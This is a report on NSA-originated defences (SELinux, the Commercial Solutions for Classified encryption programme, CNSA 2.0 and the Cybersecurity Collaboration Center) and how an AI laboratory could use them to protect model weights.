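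SELinux had little effect on speed. In 200 runs of one benchmark on a Galaxy Nexus phone, the average score fell from 4,173 to 4,165, well within the normal variation between runs. The slowdown was larger for a task chosen as a worst case in a second benchmark, where creating 1,000 empty files took 0.44 seconds instead of 0.38. A server reading a few enormous weight files makes far fewer checks per gigabyte, so it would probably slow down less, but the laboratory would have to measure that on its own machines.

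These tests used public exploits on one phone, and the people who ran them had built the defence. They show that SELinux could contain attacks its designers had not planned for, but not how it would perform against a well-funded attacker who studied the policy first.

### Kernel flaws and later evidence

SELinux runs inside the kernel, so an attacker who controls the kernel can ignore it. Smalley and Craig acknowledged that it could not protect against most kernel flaws. SELinux can sometimes keep an attacker from reaching a flaw, and Google made this a large part of Android's defence.

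In *Protecting Android with more Linux kernel defenses*, Vander Stoep (2016) reported that most of the known kernel flaws on Android were in drivers, the code that operates hardware. Apps reached drivers through a system call named ioctl, which carries many different commands. At first, SELinux could only allow or block the whole call. Google's developers added control over individual commands, so an app could be limited to the few it needed. In his talk *Android*, Vander Stoep (2016) reported that untrusted code could not directly reach most of the kernel bugs he discussed.

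Vander Stoep and Tolvanen (2018), in *Android Kernel Security*, analysed the flaws in Android's public security bulletins from September 2017 to May 2018. A third were in the kernel. Programs on the phone could attack two thirds of these kernel flaws, though access controls put many of them out of reach of ordinary apps. The remaining third, such as the Wi-Fi flaw known as KRACK, were open to attack by other routes. By these figures, restricting programs could not have helped with about one in nine of all the reported flaws, because they were kernel flaws exposed by those other routes.

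Vander Stoep and Tolvanen worked on Android at Google, and they counted reported flaws rather than attacks. Other controls also contributed, including seccomp, which limits the system calls a program can make. But they quoted Mark Brand, who worked outside the Android team in Google's vulnerability research group, Project Zero. He said that using tighter SELinux policies and seccomp to reduce what attackers could reach was by far the most effective mitigation on Android in the previous three years.

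A less encouraging case came in January 2026, when Google Project Zero (2026) described an attack on the Pixel 9 phone that started inside a media-decoding process. SELinux confined the process, but the policy let it use a video chip's driver, which the process needed for decoding. A researcher found three bugs in that driver in a couple of hours, one serious enough to give an attacker control of the kernel.

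AI servers have a comparable weakness. A program that runs a model has to use the AI accelerators' driver, so the policy must allow access to it. Limiting which programs can use the driver and which commands each can send would help, but a flaw in an allowed command could still expose the whole machine. SELinux makes theft by a compromised service or an ordinary administrator much harder. At SL5, the laboratory should expect attackers to know of exploitable kernel flaws, so it would still need an isolated network.

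### Why the transfer worked

The same design failed to spread from Mach and Fluke but succeeded in Linux, so its quality alone does not explain the outcome. Four other conditions seem to have mattered.

The work on SELinux was unclassified from the start, so university researchers could build it, conferences could publish it, and the NSA had nothing to remove before release. Releasing a secret tool's code years later is harder, because its developers may have relied on knowledge they cannot disclose.

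People outside the agency could change SELinux. The hook interface came from objections that the NSA had not anticipated, and those objections improved SELinux's chances of survival. The NSA would have lost this benefit if it had let companies use the code but not argue about the design.

Agency staff also kept working on the project. Stephen Smalley co-wrote the 1998 paper and led the move to Linux and then to Android, partly while working for an outside research company. Code that checks every file access needs constant repair as the kernel changes, and shipping it without maintainers to turn to for help would have been a serious risk for vendors.

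Finally, the NSA could not have ordered vendors to adopt SELinux, but they had their own reasons to ship it. Red Hat and Samsung wanted government and business customers, and Google wanted to contain flawed apps.

It is hard to say how much depended on the NSA. Linux would probably have had some mandatory access control anyway, since AppArmor, which now protects many Linux systems, came from a private company. But the agency paid for early research with no obvious buyer and then supplied years of expert labour, which may have brought the technology forward by several years.

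In March 2019 the NSA released Ghidra, a tool for reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without its original source code. The agency had built it for its own analysts and published it nearly complete. Researchers could install it that day without asking any vendor to change a product, so it spread much faster than SELinux had. Outside researchers also began reviewing it, and within days one had pointed out that its debugging mode opened a network port to other machines. An AI company can use Ghidra now to examine a supplier's firmware. Ghidra helps only people who choose to use it, though, while SELinux protects millions of phone owners who have never heard of it. If the NSA released an internal testing tool, it would probably spread the way Ghidra did. A new way to isolate accelerators would be more like SELinux, because chip makers and operating-system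 developers would have to adopt it first.

### What went wrong

SELinux policies grew very large. Smalley and Craig counted 96,010 permission rules in Fedora's policy, against 1,251 in the one they wrote for Android. Fedora's policy also gave every permission to 61 domains, and Android's to three. Fedora has to support almost anything its users install, while Android has a fixed set of services and already separated its apps. An AI company's weight servers are more like Android because they run a few known programs, so a short policy should be achievable there. A short policy would be much harder to write for the company's research machines, where people try new software every day.

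When SELinux lacks a rule that a legitimate program needs, the program fails, sometimes with an error that does not mention SELinux. Many administrators responded by turning SELinux off, though reliable counts are scarce. For years, online guides to installing software recommended turning it off as a first step. A company's records may therefore show SELinux on every server while it enforces nothing on some of them.

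Some Linux users suspected that the NSA had hidden a back door in the code, and the 2013 disclosures about the agency's work on cryptography added to the suspicion. Anyone can inspect SELinux, and in more than 25 years no one has publicly shown that it contains a deliberate back door. This is good evidence that there isn't one, but not proof, because a deliberate flaw can be subtle enough to look like an honest mistake.

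### Who maintains it now

The NSA no longer controls the project. Paul Moore, who maintains both SELinux and the hook framework, lists Microsoft as his employer in *SELinux Update* (Moore, 2025). The developers' mailing list has moved from an NSA server to kernel.org, according to a copy of the kernel's list of maintainers kept by the e Foundation, which develops its own version of Android.

Developers still work on SELinux every month. Over the summer, a Red Hat engineer corrected how SELinux checks files in layered file systems, which containers often use (Linux kernel, 2026). Smalley reviewed the change and Moore approved it. Torvalds merged another set of SELinux fixes on 5 October (Linux kernel, 2026).

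The agency still contributes expertise. The Linux Foundation's biographies for its 2026 security summit list Smalley as a senior technical leader at the NSA's Laboratory for Advanced Cybersecurity Research and one of SELinux's kernel maintainers. His recent work addresses a gap that affects AI clusters. Many companies run software in containers, packages that share one kernel but carry their own files and settings. In *SELinux All the Way Down*, Smalley (2025) explained that SELinux supports only one policy for a whole machine, so it usually separates containers from each other but does little inside them. He proposed namespaces, which would let each container load its own policy while the machine's policy still applied. By August 2025 he had sent kernel developers the seventh version of the proposal, a series of 42 patches (Smalley, 2025, *SELinux namespace support*).

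Although NSA created SELinux, it is also looking for simpler methods in some places. Another of its researchers, Wandke (2025), presented an access-control framework for tools built with eBPF, a way of running small programs inside the kernel, partly because developers of such tools find SELinux policy hard to adapt.

### Checks for repeating the method

A company that asks the NSA to release another defence as open code, or an official who has to judge whether a release succeeded, can look for the following:

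- **Engineers without clearances can build and test all of it.** If the release depends on a withheld component or document, outside reviewers cannot judge it and foreign staff may be unable to use it.
- **Someone outside the agency can approve changes.** If every change still comes from NSA staff two years later, the project could die with a reorganisation or a budget cut.
- **The agency has named the people who will maintain it, and for how long.** A press release with no maintainer is a bad sign. SELinux needed more than a decade of paid work to reach phones.
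- **A vendor has a reason to turn it on by default.** The company should ask its chip and software suppliers before it asks the NSA, since they would have to ship the result.
- **The count covers machines that enforce it.** The laboratory should have each server report its mode automatically, and treat any in permissive mode as unprotected. Officials should ask for the same figure in place of downloads or installations.
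- **The policy is getting tighter.** A growing number of unrestricted domains usually means that people have fixed faults by removing protection.
- **Testers froze the policy before they attacked it.** They should record every rule they changed during the test and include at least one kernel flaw.

The laboratory can run the simplest test itself by giving a dummy file the *weights* label, logging in as root by every route its administrators use, and trying to copy the file. Each attempt should fail and appear in the log, and someone on the security team should ask about it the same day.

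## Commercial Solutions for Classified and its requirements for commercial products

Under an NSA programme called Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC), government agencies protect classified data, up to Top Secret, by passing it through two independent layers of commercial encryption. The NSA publishes detailed designs for building these layers from products anyone can buy. The encryption protects data sent between buildings or stored on a drive that gets lost, which SELinux can't do because it only controls what programs may do on one machine.

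A company can read most of the requirements and buy the same equipment, but the NSA won't approve what it builds. The requirements also don't cover the memory of running accelerators, where an AI company's weights spend much of their time.

### Why the NSA turned to commercial products

An agency that wanted to send classified data over an outside network used to need Type 1 encryption equipment, which can take years to develop and certify. The government also controls the equipment's movement, so someone has to account for each device and its keys from delivery to destruction. This was tolerable for an encryptor installed at a military base but worked badly for phones and tablets, because newer commercial models had often come out by the time a secure version was ready.

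With CSfC, the NSA tried to get enough protection by having agencies combine commercial products. Any one product may contain a flaw that an attacker knows about and its maker doesn't. If the data passes through two products with different code, the attacker needs a usable flaw in each. The NSA's Information Assurance Directorate issued version 1.0 of the *Multi-Site Virtual Private Network Capability Package* in August 2012. According to the NSA's *CSfC Handbook*, agencies can field such solutions "in months, not years".

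The NSA now requires its staff to consider CSfC first when an agency needs protection, and keeps Type 1 equipment for needs that commercial products can't meet.

### Choosing a design

An agency starts with a capability package, the NSA's design for one kind of problem. A package covers the types of component, the order in which data passes through them and their settings, and leaves the choice of brand to the agency. Annexes add rules on matters that several packages have in common, such as keys. The current versions, according to the NSA's *Capability Packages*, are these:

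| Document | What it is for | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile Access | Phones and laptops that reach a classified network from outside | 2.8.0, 27 March 2026 |
| Campus WLAN | The same devices on Wi-Fi inside a controlled site | 3.2.0, 27 March 2026 |
| Multi-Site Connectivity | Links between networks at the same security level | 1.3.0, 27 March 2026 |
| Data at Rest | Stored data on a device that is off, or that nobody has logged in to | 5.1.0, March 2026 |
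| Tactical | Portable network equipment in the field | 1.0.0, 1 July 2024 |
| Key Management Annex | Certificates that identify the encryption devices | 3.0.0, 27 March 2026 |
| Symmetric Key Management Annex | Secret keys installed on both devices in advance | 3.0.0, 27 March 2026 |
| Enterprise Gray Annex | Running several packages on shared equipment | 1.2.0, 27 March 2026 |
| Continuous Monitoring Annex | Watching the network between and around the layers | 2.0.0 |
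| Wireless Intrusion Detection Annex | Spotting rogue Wi-Fi equipment | 2.0.0, 5 March 2024 |

The NSA reviews the packages twice a year. Some requirements have two versions, a minimum called the threshold and a better alternative called the objective, which may become mandatory in a later edition. A company copying a package should therefore buy products that meet the objectives where it can.

Each package also has a classified risk assessment, which agencies download from the government's Secret and Top Secret networks, so outsiders can read the NSA's design but not its account of how the design might fail.

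### Choosing the parts

The agency then picks products from the components list, which names exact models and software versions and can offer few choices. In January 2025, the NSA's *CSfC Components List* included gateways from seven makers for IPsec, the usual protocol for encrypted tunnels between networks. One of the seven was approved only for tactical use. Only two makers, Cisco and Aruba, had listed equipment for MACsec, which encrypts traffic on an Ethernet link. Several categories, including email clients, had no products.

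A manufacturer that wants its product on the list first builds it to a protection profile, a public set of security requirements and tests for one type of technology. An independent laboratory runs the tests. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), the US body that oversees such evaluations under an international scheme called Common Criteria, checks the results and issues a certificate. The NSA allows up to 180 days for an evaluation, and some take less than 90.

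A product that passes must still get onto the CSfC list, which NIAP describes as a separate process. The NSA may require stronger features that NIAP treats as optional. The maker fills in a questionnaire for each product and signs an agreement to fix vulnerabilities promptly. The NSA also considers whether the maker has fixed flaws willingly in the past, where its parts come from and whether foreign interests own or influence the maker. The agency tells the maker its decision, but a private buyer sees only whether the product is on the list.

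In the NSA newsletter *CSfC Bits & Bytes*, the programme's staff told makers that a listing takes time and money, and that many government purchases require one. Red Hat had a similar reason to persist with SELinux. A private company can buy a listed model through ordinary channels, so it benefits from the evaluation without paying for it.

Laboratories test whether a product does what the profile requires, but these tests do not find every mistake in millions of lines of code. In October 2023, Cisco disclosed that attackers were exploiting a flaw in the web management interface of IOS XE, the operating system on many of its routers and switches. The January 2025 list included many IOS XE products. CSfC's second layer is meant to provide protection from the time an attacker discovers such a flaw until it is repaired.

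### Keeping the layers apart, keyed and watched

The two layers normally have to come from different manufacturers. The NSA now lets one manufacturer supply both if it documents that the two products have significantly different code, shows how their cryptographic libraries, hardware and development teams differ, and shows that using one supplier adds no supply-chain risk. By January 2025 the NSA had accepted this argument from Curtiss-Wright, Samsung and Galleon Embedded Computing, in each case for stored data. A company copying the rule can't see the manufacturers' evidence, so it would do better to buy from two manufacturers.

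Before two gateways can set up a tunnel, each has to prove its identity, usually with a certificate, a signed file that ties a device to its public key. The Key Management Annex covers who issues certificates and how. The Symmetric Key Management Annex also allows an agency to install a secret key on both gateways beforehand, which protects the traffic even if someone later breaks the public-key cryptography.

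CSfC names the parts of a network by colour. The red network carries unencrypted data, the gray network lies between the two encryption devices and carries data with one layer of encryption, and the black network is the outside network, where the data has two layers. The gray network is a good place to look for intruders because almost all its traffic should be encrypted packets between known devices, so a new machine or an unexpected connection stands out far more than on an office network. The Continuous Monitoring Annex sets requirements for this monitoring and for how often staff review the data it collects.

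An agency may design and install all this itself, but the NSA strongly recommends using a trusted integrator, a contractor that the NSA has vetted. The integrator doesn't approve the finished system. Integrators must meet a recognised quality standard, and at least one team member must hold a clearance that matches the classification of the data. Vetting takes about a month, and the NSA doesn't charge for it.

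### Registering and renewing

The agency registers the finished system with the CSfC programme office. It tells the office its plan, ideally before buying anything, and receives a registration number. After the office comments on the draft forms, the agency configures and tests the equipment. It then submits the signed forms with a compliance checklist, network diagrams, test results and, for network packages, documents on certificates and on keeping the service running in an emergency. If everything conforms, the NSA sends a letter acknowledging the registration, which normally lasts a year. The NSA sends reminders 120, 60 and 30 days before expiry. When a new edition of the package appears, the agency may keep following the old one until it renews its registration.

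The Deputy National Manager, a senior NSA official, accepts the risk inherent in the published design. The agency's authorising official, who decides whether a system may operate, is responsible for ensuring that the installed equipment follows that design. According to a 2020 copy of the NSA's *Solution Registration*, an agency that departs from the package needs a deviation signed by the NSA. The agency must accept the risk of deploying the system whether or not it departs from the package.

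An acknowledgement letter, backed by tests that the agency ran or commissioned, is therefore evidence that the paperwork matched the design on one date. It is weaker evidence of the state of the equipment six months later.

### How much a shared flaw costs

The case for two layers depends on their independence. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 0.01 chance of getting through each layer in a year. If the layers are independent, the chance of getting through both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Adding a 0.001 chance of a flaw that opens both layers at once raises the total to 0.001 + (0.999 × 0.0001), or about 0.0011, which is about eleven times as high.

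| Assumed case | Chance each layer fails | Chance of a shared flaw | Chance both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent layers | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| A shared flaw is possible | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0011 |
| Much better products, same shared flaw | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0010 |
| Same products, rarer shared flaw | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

Two layers that may share a flaw are still about nine times better than a single layer. But once the shared flaw accounts for most of the risk, using products that are ten times stronger reduces the risk by only 9 per cent, while making the shared flaw ten times rarer reduces it by more than four fifths. Nobody knows the real probabilities for any pair of products, so a buyer can use these numbers to decide where to spend effort but not to judge how safe a link is.

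Shared flaws have several real sources:

- **Code.** Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in 2014 in the free encryption library OpenSSL, affected products from Cisco, Juniper and many other makers at once. Different product categories don't guarantee different code either. In January 2025 the components list had Cisco equipment running IOS XE under both IPsec and MACsec.
- **Weak keys.** In 2017 researchers disclosed that the chip maker Infineon's code for generating RSA keys produced keys that attackers could break. The error affected computers from several brands and Estonia's national identity cards.
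- **People and management tools.** One administrator who can log in to both gateways can open both, and so can a thief who steals that administrator's laptop. The same goes for a single certificate authority that issues identities for both layers.
- **Algorithms.** Gateways from different makers, with no code in common, may still rely on the same mathematics.

Someone could also weaken an algorithm or standard deliberately, and different suppliers would not help if both had implemented it faithfully.

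The layers' independence becomes harder to keep over time, because an attacker who records the encrypted traffic doesn't need both flaws at the same time. He can decrypt the outer layer with a flaw found this year and wait for a way through the inner one. Patching a gateway protects future traffic, but the recordings remain exposed if the attacker can still recover the old keys.

### The quantum deadline

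Public-key cryptography is the clearest example of algorithms that both layers share. The long-standing CSfC rules call for RSA, Diffie-Hellman or elliptic-curve methods to exchange keys and sign messages. A large enough quantum computer could break all three, and therefore both tunnels, regardless of who made the gateways. No one has publicly demonstrated such a machine, but classified data can stay sensitive for decades, and an adversary could record traffic now and decrypt it later.

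The NSA's replacement is the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0, or CNSA 2.0. Stern (2026) lists its general-purpose algorithms, all of which NIST has published:

- AES-256 to encrypt data.
- SHA-384 or SHA-512 to compute hashes, short fingerprints that reveal whether data has changed.
- ML-KEM-1024 to agree keys.
- ML-DSA-87 to sign messages and files.

The new parts of the suite are ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The suite also includes LMS and XMSS, two older hash-based methods, for signing software and firmware. AES-256 and the SHA hashes were already in use and remain because quantum computers threaten them much less.

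Stern (2025) gives the general timetable for national security systems, though some products may have their own dates. The NSA expects newly acquired systems to be capable of quantum resistance from 2027, all equipment to be capable of it by 2030, and the systems to use it by 2031. NIST has proposed disallowing the vulnerable public-key methods by 2035. In 2022, the NSA had expected the whole transition to finish by 2035, according to Federal News Network's *NSA releases 'post-quantum' guidance for national security system owners, operators and vendors*. Its most urgent item then was software signing, for which it wanted vendors to support and prefer the new algorithms by 2025 and use only those by 2030.

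The March 2026 editions of CSfC's Mobile Access and Campus WLAN packages and its Key Management Annex introduce CNSA 2.0 algorithms only as objectives, so an agency could register a new system that year without using them. Anyone buying gateways this autumn should ask the maker for a dated commitment to support ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87, and ask whether the current hardware can run them after an update.

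These requirements do not bind private companies. The NSA (2024) addressed them to owners of national security systems and their vendors, and said it was not dictating algorithms to anyone else.

How much the deadline matters to an AI company depends on what it is protecting. Frontier models go out of date quickly, and a thief who couldn't decrypt a 2026 model until the mid-2030s would probably find better ones available for free by then. Records about staff or security weaknesses may stay sensitive for longer. Signatures pose a separate risk, because an attacker with a quantum computer could forge an update for any gateway that still trusted the old methods. The AI companies' recent cryptographic discoveries are a reason not to plan on the longest estimates.

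### Linking the laboratory's two data centres

The hypothetical laboratory wants to link its two sites for traffic such as security logs, software builds and job schedules. It would still move its model weights on encrypted drives, as the draft SL5 standard requires.

The Multi-Site Connectivity package fits the link. It joins networks at the same security level through two nested tunnels, each of which may use IPsec or MACsec. If the laboratory leased a dedicated fibre between the buildings, it could use MACsec for the outer tunnel and IPsec for the inner one, so that a flaw in one protocol would not compromise both tunnels. From the January 2025 list, it might choose Cisco switches for the outer layer and Juniper firewalls for the inner. It would have to check the current list. It would also have to look up separately whether the cryptographic modules meet Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, because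 the draft standard requires this and the components list doesn't record it.

A log file leaving the first site would pass through these stages:

1. The Juniper firewall encrypts the file and sends it into the gray network.
2. The Cisco switch encrypts it again and puts it on the fibre.
3. At the second site, another Cisco switch removes the outer layer.
4. Another Juniper firewall removes the inner layer and passes the file to the log server.

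Someone who taps the fibre gets data with two layers of encryption. An attacker who takes over the outer switch reaches the gray network, where the data still has one layer of encryption. To go further, the attacker has to attack the firewall, and those attempts should show up on a network that carries almost no other traffic.

This arrangement would protect the laboratory less if one team ran all four devices. Two teams of four, with separate accounts, workstations and certificate authorities, would stop any one person from decrypting both layers. Eight people is a small number for a company with 3,000 staff. Staffing the teams would be easier than keeping them separate during an overnight fault, when the quickest fix is to give one engineer both passwords.

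Encryption protects data on the link from outsiders but doesn't limit what insiders send. If the link ran at 10 gigabits a second, someone who moved the 2-terabyte model to a server attached to it could send the whole file across in about 27 minutes. The laboratory would need other ways to keep the weights separate, including a cap on traffic.

For the drives, the Data at Rest package offers a second pair of layers, such as hardware encryption in the drive and software encryption. These layers protect confidentiality while the drive is off or locked. The NSA warns that they do not protect the integrity of a device that has left its users' control. If a drive goes missing, even for an afternoon, the laboratory should not plug it in when it turns up, because someone may have altered it. The sending site should sign the weights with ML-DSA-87, and when a drive arrives normally, the receiving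 site should check the signature before loading them.

### What a company can copy and what only an agency gets

The laboratory could do all of this without asking anyone. The capability packages and annexes are on the NSA's website, along with tables that map their requirements to the government's standard security controls. The components list, the protection profiles, NIAP's list of evaluated products and the CNSA 2.0 algorithms are also public. The laboratory can also adapt a package to its needs, which an agency can't do without a signed deviation. However, the NSA sends out the workbook with the compliance checklist only on request, and may not give it to a company without a government customer.

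The company cannot register its link because registration is only for national security systems and systems that protect their data. Without registration, the company receives no acknowledgement letter, and no NSA official accepts the design's risk on its behalf. If the link fails, the company's own executives bear the loss and the blame. The company also cannot read the classified risk assessments or count on receiving the warnings about particular components that the NSA issues to operators of national security systems.

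Hiring a trusted integrator would help somewhat. The integrator's cleared staff may have read the risk assessments for their government work, and that experience can help them make better choices. But they can't tell the laboratory what the assessments contain, so it would have to accept some recommendations without explanation.

If a government customer asks the laboratory to run a model on a classified network, however, the customer could register the links to that system, and its integrators could approach the NSA through the customer.

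The laboratory might still send the NSA its design, list each departure from the package, and ask whether any of them would defeat the purpose of the two layers. An official could perhaps answer yes or no without disclosing an assessment.

### Weights in use

Together, the main packages protect data in transit and data on a device that is off or locked. While a model is serving customers, its weights stay in accelerator memory, often for weeks at a time, decrypted so that the chips can compute with them. The main packages don't cover data in this state, so anyone who controls the server's operating system may be able to read the weights, however many layers of encryption protect them in storage and in transit.

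AI companies differ from the users for whom the NSA first wrote the packages. An officer's laptop is switched off most of the time, so two layers of disk encryption cover most of the danger if it is stolen. An AI company's servers that hold model weights are almost always on. The Data at Rest package would help the company protect drives that are in transit, have failed or are being discarded, which is worthwhile but addresses only a small part of the risk.

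Confidential computing is the closest equivalent to CSfC for protecting data in memory. But few suppliers make advanced accelerators, and a single machine normally uses one maker's chips, so there may be no independent second layer to buy. Encrypting the weights on disk with another company's software doesn't solve this, because the accelerator still needs them decrypted.

The packages also leave out problems that have nothing to do with encryption:

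- Links between networks of different security levels need the filters described earlier.
- Someone with legitimate access can misuse it.
- A hostile customer may try to copy a model's abilities by asking it many questions.

Companies can ask for more through the technical communities where the NSA and industry write protection profiles, or by commenting on the NSA's packages. An AI company and a chip maker could propose a profile for memory protection on accelerators. Agencies are putting AI models on classified networks, so the work would serve the NSA's own customers, which makes it a much easier request than help with a commercial data centre. The profile would be public, but the work would take several years and depend on chip makers agreeing to build to it.

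### Cost, delay and the ways deployments fail

The public evidence on how well CSfC works is thin. In its FAQ, the NSA gives no count of registered systems, no cost figures and no tally of failed compliance reviews. On cost, it says only that competition between manufacturers may save money. The agency's yearly count of certified components doesn't show how many networks use them. The programme's age and its place as the NSA's first choice suggest that agencies use it widely, but don't show whether they follow the packages after receiving the letter.

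The NSA's *Capability Package Annex Schedule* projected the new multi-site package for February 2026 and the new wireless package for May. Both came out on 27 March, so the multi-site package was about a month late and the wireless package more than a month early. The NSA gives no standard time for registration. The time depends on the forms, the number of deviations and the urgency of the mission.

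Evaluation also keeps users on older software. In January 2025, about three months after Google released Android 15, the newest phones on the components list ran Android 14, and most of the listed phones still ran Android 13. A buyer has to weigh the assurance of a tested version against the fixes in a newer one. A 2020 copy of the NSA's *Trusted Integrator List* also warned that modifying a product may invalidate its certification. The laboratory has no such certification, so it should normally install a security fix as soon as it has tested it.

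The NSA also marked seven of the twelve hardware-encrypted drive products on the January 2025 list as products that may lack evaluation against one of two required profiles, so agencies that use them need a deviation. It listed one Cisco authentication server as still under evaluation, although its rules say a product must finish evaluation before it is listed. That label may have been out of date. Either way, a buyer should look up the certificate and not rely on the list alone.

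Products can also come off the list, for instance when the maker decides not to keep the certification current. According to the NSA's *Archived Components List*, agencies have two years from the removal date to replace such a product. Elsewhere, the NSA tells them to replace it when they renew or change the system, or sooner if a security risk requires it. Since most registrations last a year, an agency following the second rule would usually have to replace the product before the two years were up. An unregistered company gets no renewal notice. Two years after installation, the laboratory might still be running a gateway that appeared to work normally but that its maker had stopped fixing.

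To check whether a registered system still has two working layers, an inspector can start with the checklist, network diagrams and test results that the agency must already hold. The inspector should then compare the software versions in those documents with the versions on the devices, and ask for the names of everyone who can administer each layer. If the same person can administer both, the layers are less independent than they appear in the diagram.

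## The Cybersecurity Collaboration Center and intelligence shared with companies

The Cybersecurity Collaboration Center is the NSA office that gives companies threat intelligence and free help defending their networks. The agency opened it in December 2020 in a business park outside its headquarters fence (NSA, 2021). Before that, the NSA usually passed what it knew to other government bodies, which shared it with industry.

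In SIGNAL Media's *NSA Collaboration Center Cuts Cybersecurity Chaos*, Morgan Adamski, who ran the centre in its early years, said she wanted the agency's specialists to talk directly to the people defending company networks because "the conversation is really where the value is". These conversations take place on unclassified systems, so a company's analysts can take part from their own desks.

Warnings about attackers' servers go out of date quickly, so a company gets little from the center unless someone on its staff can act on them the day they arrive.

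### Joining, and what each side sends

The eligibility rule on the NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services* page is short (DIB stands for defence industrial base). A company qualifies if it has an active contract with the Department of War, as a prime contractor or a subcontractor, or if it has access to the department's non-public information. Joining takes four steps:

1. The company fills in a short form on the centre's website or emails the team.
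2. The NSA checks that the company qualifies and arranges a call if either side has questions.
3. The company signs an agreement, which the NSA (2024) calls the DIB Framework agreement in a leaflet for contractors.
4. The company picks one or more of the services, and commercial providers help to set them up.

Bailey Bickley, who led the centre's work with defence companies, told ClearanceJobs that enrolment usually takes a couple of days, mostly because of scheduling, but sometimes takes less than an hour. She said partners sign a non-disclosure agreement covering the sensitive information each side shares. The department's chief information officer pays for the services.

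The NSA sends companies indicators (technical signs of an attack, such as a domain name hackers use), scan results and answers to questions. Companies send back what they see on their own networks, where the agency has little visibility. They don't have to report incidents to the centre, although their defence contracts may require them to report to the department. The NSA (2024) cites section 1642(b) of the 2019 defence authorisation act and a 2020 delegation of authority for the defence industrial base as the legal basis for the exchange.

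The hypothetical laboratory has many staff who are not US citizens, so before signing it should ask whether they may join the exchanges and read what the NSA sends. It should also ask which of its data the agency would keep, and for how long.

### What the free services do

**Protective DNS** filters requests to the domain name system, which computers use to turn a website's name into a numeric address. It checks each requested name against lists of known malicious domains and blocks the request if the name is listed, so the connection fails. The lists combine commercial data with indicators from the NSA, which was adding about 100 a week when Bickley spoke to ClearanceJobs.

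The filter can't stop malware that connects straight to a numeric address, uses a domain nobody has listed as malicious yet, or sends stolen files through an ordinary cloud service. It would also do nothing on an isolated network that can't reach outside name servers. The laboratory would use it on its office and research networks, where an intruder would probably start.

In return, the NSA receives DNS data and analyses it for signs of foreign hacking. These records can reveal which suppliers and customers a company's staff contact and which outside tools they use. A small manufacturer may not mind this, but an AI company might want to know whether the agency receives every DNS request or only the blocked ones.

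**Attack surface management** lists the company's machines that anyone on the internet can reach, scans them for weaknesses and ranks the results, with flaws that attackers are already exploiting near the top. It would help the laboratory find a forgotten server, but it doesn't scan inside the network where the weights are.

**Autonomous penetration testing** uses AI software to try to break into the company's internal network, acting as either an outsider or a malicious insider. The software repeats each test after the company makes a repair. The NSA designed the service for small businesses with no testing experience. The laboratory could already hire good testers, so it would probably learn less from the service than they would.

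**Threat intelligence collaboration** is the service the laboratory would want most. The NSA sets up a channel with the company's analysts, shares intelligence about threats to defence companies and takes questions. The centre uses the company's preferred chat platform, such as Microsoft Teams, Slack or Amazon Chime. Some channels include only one company, while others include many from the same sector.

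### From an intercepted message to a warning

Suppose the NSA intercepts a message on 3 October in which a foreign hacker tells a colleague about a domain he has registered, *files-sync.example*. He plans to use it to steal models from US AI companies, starting with those that use a particular brand of storage gateway. The analysts think they know which unit he works for, but they aren't certain.

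NSA staff can't send this report to the laboratory because it would reveal that the agency can read the hacker's messages. Adamski told SIGNAL Media how staff sanitise such information. They choose the partners best placed to use it, pick out the parts a company can act on, lower the classification of those parts as far as they can, and send them through the most suitable channel. The laboratory might receive a one-line instruction to block *files-sync.example* and search its logs for the name.

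| | Classified report | Shared warning | Effect on the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | A message between two hackers | "State-sponsored activity" | It can't judge how reliable the information is |
| Certainty | Doubt about which unit is responsible | No level of confidence | It can't tell how drastic its response should be |
| Context | The hackers want model weights and will start with a storage gateway | A domain name | It doesn't know to check the gateway first |
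| Time | Collected on 3 October | Sent hours or weeks later | It may block the domain after the theft |

Losing the source can also make a warning look better supported than it is. The laboratory might receive the same domain from the NSA and a commercial security vendor, and treat them as two independent sources. But the vendor may be one of the centre's partners and have got the domain from the NSA.

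The damage from delay depends on when the hacker acts. If the hacker started using the domain on 10 October, a warning sent within a day would let the laboratory block it in time. A warning sent four weeks later could only help the laboratory check whether someone had already got in, and only if it had kept its logs. Adamski said at a conference in March 2024 that sanitising used to take weeks or months and now took hours, according to MeriTalk. That is her own account, and it's unclear whether those hours include the time analysts need to notice and understand the intelligence.

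Adamski also said that partners sometimes told the centre its information was not what they needed. They asked for technical details of the malware so that they could write a signature, a rule that recognises the malware itself. A good signature can keep working after the attacker changes domains. The laboratory could ask the NSA for a signature, or ask what to check first if the agency can't explain why. An answer such as "Inspect the management accounts on your storage gateways this week" would keep much of the useful context without mentioning a message.

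### The Microsoft Exchange flaws of 2021

According to the NSA's announcement of the centre's first year, the centre also disclosed several vulnerabilities to software makers in 2021, including five critical ones in Microsoft Exchange, an email system that many organisations run on their own servers. The agency attributed the disclosures to its vulnerability research, which it does partly because the government relies on commercial products. Outside researchers had reported the separate set of Exchange flaws that Chinese state-backed hackers exploited early that year.

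Most companies benefited through a software update. They didn't need to know how the NSA had found the flaws or have a contract with the Department of War. The lack of detail about the source and certainty of the information did little harm, because Microsoft could test the flaws itself and the fix worked regardless of who had found them.

The loss of context and time could still matter. In its short account, the agency didn't say how long it had known about the flaws or whether any attacker had used them. A company that knew of earlier attacks would have searched its servers for intruders as well as installing the update, since an update doesn't remove someone already inside. The timing also depended on the agency's decision to disclose the flaws instead of keeping them for spying.

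The case is good evidence that the NSA can improve commercial software for everyone, but much weaker evidence about intelligence sharing, because the public account doesn't connect the flaws to any intercepted communication.

### Partners, activity and attacks prevented

The number of partners has grown quickly, but the published figures don't all count the same thing. *NSA’s 2022 Cybersecurity Year in Review Highlights Growing Partnerships; Rob Joyce Quoted* (Bennet, 2022) reports more than 300 "collaborations" in the previous 12 months, which may not mean 300 companies.

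| Date | Reported figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Fewer than 10 partners | NSA |
| December 2021 | More than 100 partners | NSA |
| December 2022 | More than 300 collaborations in 12 months | Bennet |
| Early 2024 | About 850 partners | SIGNAL Media |
| March 2024 | More than 1,000 partners | MeriTalk |
| End of fiscal 2024 | More than 1,300 partners | NSA |

Most of these partners probably have a fairly light connection to the centre. By the end of fiscal 2024, 1,000 companies had enrolled in the free services, and more than 90 per cent of them were small or medium-sized. Only about 100 partners were large businesses such as cloud and internet providers.

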